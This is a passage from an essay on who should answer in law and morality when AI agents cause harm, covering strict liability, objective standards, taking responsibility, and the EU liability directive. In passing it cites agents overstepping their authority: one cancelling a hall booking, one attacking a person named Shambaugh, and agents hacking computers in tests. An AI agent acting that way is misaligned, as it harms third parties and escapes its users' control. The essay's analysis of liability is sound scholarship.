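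The comparison with cars is weaker for some of what developers do. A test in which hundreds of agents try to hack computers for days with their usual safeguards off is uncommon and plainly dangerous, so a court could apply strict liability to it, as with blasting, without applying the same rule to the treasurer's agent. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued for strict liability for the most dangerous AI development. He also wanted courts to award extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was risking a disaster it could not pay for. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for how their systems behave. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) also identifies gaps in current law, above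 all for model developers.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI programs have no intentions, rules that depend on intent could give the people who use them an undeserved immunity. They say courts should instead apply objective standards to those people and ask whether the conduct was reasonable, and that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. This would remove the advantage that the hall gained by replacing its caretaker. It wouldn't require strict liability everywhere, since a court could ask whether the cancellation would have been reasonable if a caretaker had made it.

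*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a way to find fault in such cases without making the AI a legal person. It treats a system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. Goal-directed behaviour stands in for intent, the system's predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. The notes in which agents at OpenAI called the attack outside their scope would be important evidence. But an agent's prediction shows that its developer foresaw the harm only if someone at the company was reading the notes, or should have been.

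Other proposals from 2026 would base liability on the interaction between a person and an AI system. This is attractive when instructions are vague, because a first request may reveal less than what follows it. A court could compare Bird, who tried to reverse the cancellation when he learned of it, with the operator whose agent attacked Shambaugh and who told it not to ask. But a person who gives one instruction and never looks again leaves very little interaction to examine, so the approach would need a rule that counts silence against someone who had reason to check.

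### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Even if the visitor gets her £20,000, she may want somebody from the hall to come to see her, explain what happened and apologise. Two philosophers have argued that people can owe her more than money when nobody is to blame.

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener compares taking responsibility to giving consent. A patient who consents to an operation changes what the surgeon may do to her. Kiener thinks that after an AI system causes harm, certain people can similarly make themselves answerable for it by declaring that they take responsibility. If the committee's chair tells the visitor that the hall takes responsibility, and doesn't just express sympathy, she may then demand an explanation from him, and he would wrong her by refusing one.

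The idea that people can take responsibility by declaring it makes sense of something they often do, but someone who can choose to take responsibility can presumably also choose not to. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh came forward, but only anonymously. A company's lawyers might advise it never to declare responsibility in case a court treated that as an admission.

In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Trystan Goetze argues that people can be morally entangled with what others do, as parents are with what their children do. A mother whose son breaks a neighbour's window ought to apologise and arrange for its repair, even if she supervised him well. Goetze thinks computing professionals stand in a similar relation to the systems they design, so they have to respond when those systems do harm, whether or not they are willing, and even if they are not to blame.

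It is less clear how far entanglement extends. Hundreds of engineers may have worked on a model, and separate apologies from each would do little for the visitor, so it would make more sense for the company to respond on their behalf. Goetze's argument concerns designers, but it could extend to the treasurer, who let the agent write to contractors in the hall's name. She is more closely connected to the cancellation than an engineer who has never heard of the hall, although she understands the agent much less.

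Suppose the treasurer and the company both took reasonable care, and no sensible precaution would have prevented the cancellation. The company pays the visitor, and the treasurer explains and apologises. This closes the gap in compensation and gives the visitor someone answerable. The gap in blame that Matthias described remains, because taking responsibility for an accident does not make a person guilty of it. Kiener and Goetze do not suggest that it does.

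Whether anything is still missing depends on why the visitor wants someone to blame. If she thinks somebody must have been careless, she may be mistaken, and a full explanation could show her that. If she accepts that everyone was careful and still wants a culprit, it is hard to see what more anyone owes her. Someone who thinks an agent's bad choice itself calls for blame will disagree, and no payment or apology will satisfy that demand.

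### Small users and large developers

Liability without fault can be unfair to the person who has to pay. A volunteer treasurer who took reasonable care and then received a bill for £20,000 would feel punished, even if the court called it compensation. She earns nothing from the agent, cannot change how it behaves and may have no insurance. The company that sold it profits from each sale, can add safeguards and can spread the cost over all its customers by raising the price a little. These are good reasons to make the company pay first and to charge the treasurer only if she was careless.

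These reasons depend more on a party's role than on its size. A bank that lets agents decide which customers' accounts to close is also only a user, but it chooses how much latitude to give them, profits from that latitude and can insure itself. It would be fair to treat the bank as the agents' employer. A student who writes a small program in the evenings counts as a developer, but strict liability could ruin him.

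The European Parliament and Council's directive draws roughly this line, making manufacturers but not private users liable without fault. A company cannot limit its liability to an injured person by contract, and a careless act by someone else, such as the treasurer, does not reduce that liability. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. A small firm that sells a software component can get the product's manufacturer to agree not to recover compensation from it, but the injured person can still sue both. AB 316 covers a volunteer who used an AI system as well as the company that developed it, but it only removes a defence, so neither has to pay without some other legal ground.

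Protecting small users and hobbyists can leave a victim with nobody to sue. If a careful volunteer ran free software and it injured someone, the victim might get nothing under the directive. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot recover from anyone liable, preferably without public money, and a country could design its own scheme for agents. A charge on the use of commercial models could fund it and would reach many people who run free agent software. Bird's copy of OpenClaw, for example, relied on a model from Anthropic.
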